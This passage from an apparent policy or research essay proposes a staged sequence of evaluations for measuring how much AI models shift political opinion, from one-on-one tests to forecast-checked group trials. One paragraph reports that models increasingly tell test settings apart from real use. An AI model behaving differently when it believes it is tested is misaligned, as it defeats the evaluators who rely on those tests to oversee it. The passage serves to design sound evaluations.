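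Evaluations can separate the factors that depend on the model from those that depend on people. A new release may change the effect per conversation, which a persuasion test can measure in days. How many friends people talk to, and whether they need a second source before they believe a claim, should change much more slowly. Researchers could measure these factors once with one model and reuse the results for its successors, repeating the expensive studies only when a release introduces a new behavior, such as speaking aloud or raising political subjects unprompted.

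Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, which is a further weakness of tests before release. This matters little when researchers instruct a model to persuade, but more when they test whether it leans to one side in ordinary conversation. That kind of test should use prompts that look like real questions and be followed by a check on real traffic after release.

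### A sequence of tests

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for proof can leave society exposed. Running the cheap tests on every model and the expensive ones only when earlier results justify them is a reasonable compromise. One possible sequence is:

| Stage | What researchers do | Result that justifies the next stage |
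|---|---|---|
| 1 | One-on-one test of each new model alongside an older one, with attitudes, a real action and a check for political lean | The new model clearly beats the older one on either measure, or its ordinary answers favour one side |
| 2 | Unpaid invitations, or a count of how often the subject arises in normal use, with follow-ups after one and six months | Reach, uptake, effect and persistence together could plausibly move national opinion by 0.1 points, even before spillover |
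| 3 | Transmission chains, two-source experiments and an opposing chatbot | The forecast range includes both harmless and unacceptable outcomes, mainly because of uncertainty about spillover |
| 4 | Two-stage trial in consenting groups, with a published forecast beforehand | The result falls outside the forecast range, which calls for a corrected model and a second trial |

The 0.1-point figure is only an example. A change that small would decide only the very closest elections, so a regulator might choose a higher one. Whoever chooses the figure should do so before seeing the results. Developers also needn't wait for the final stage to add safeguards. If stage 2 shows that an assistant in daily use is moving millions of people by a point, its developer can correct the lean at once and study the spillover later.

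A model whose arguments work mainly through a second source would score badly at stage 1 and never reach the experiments that could detect this. Evaluators should therefore send a random selection of low-scoring models or prompts, perhaps one in ten, on to stages 2 and 3. If these do as well there as those that passed, the stage 1 score is a poor basis for deciding which models to study further.
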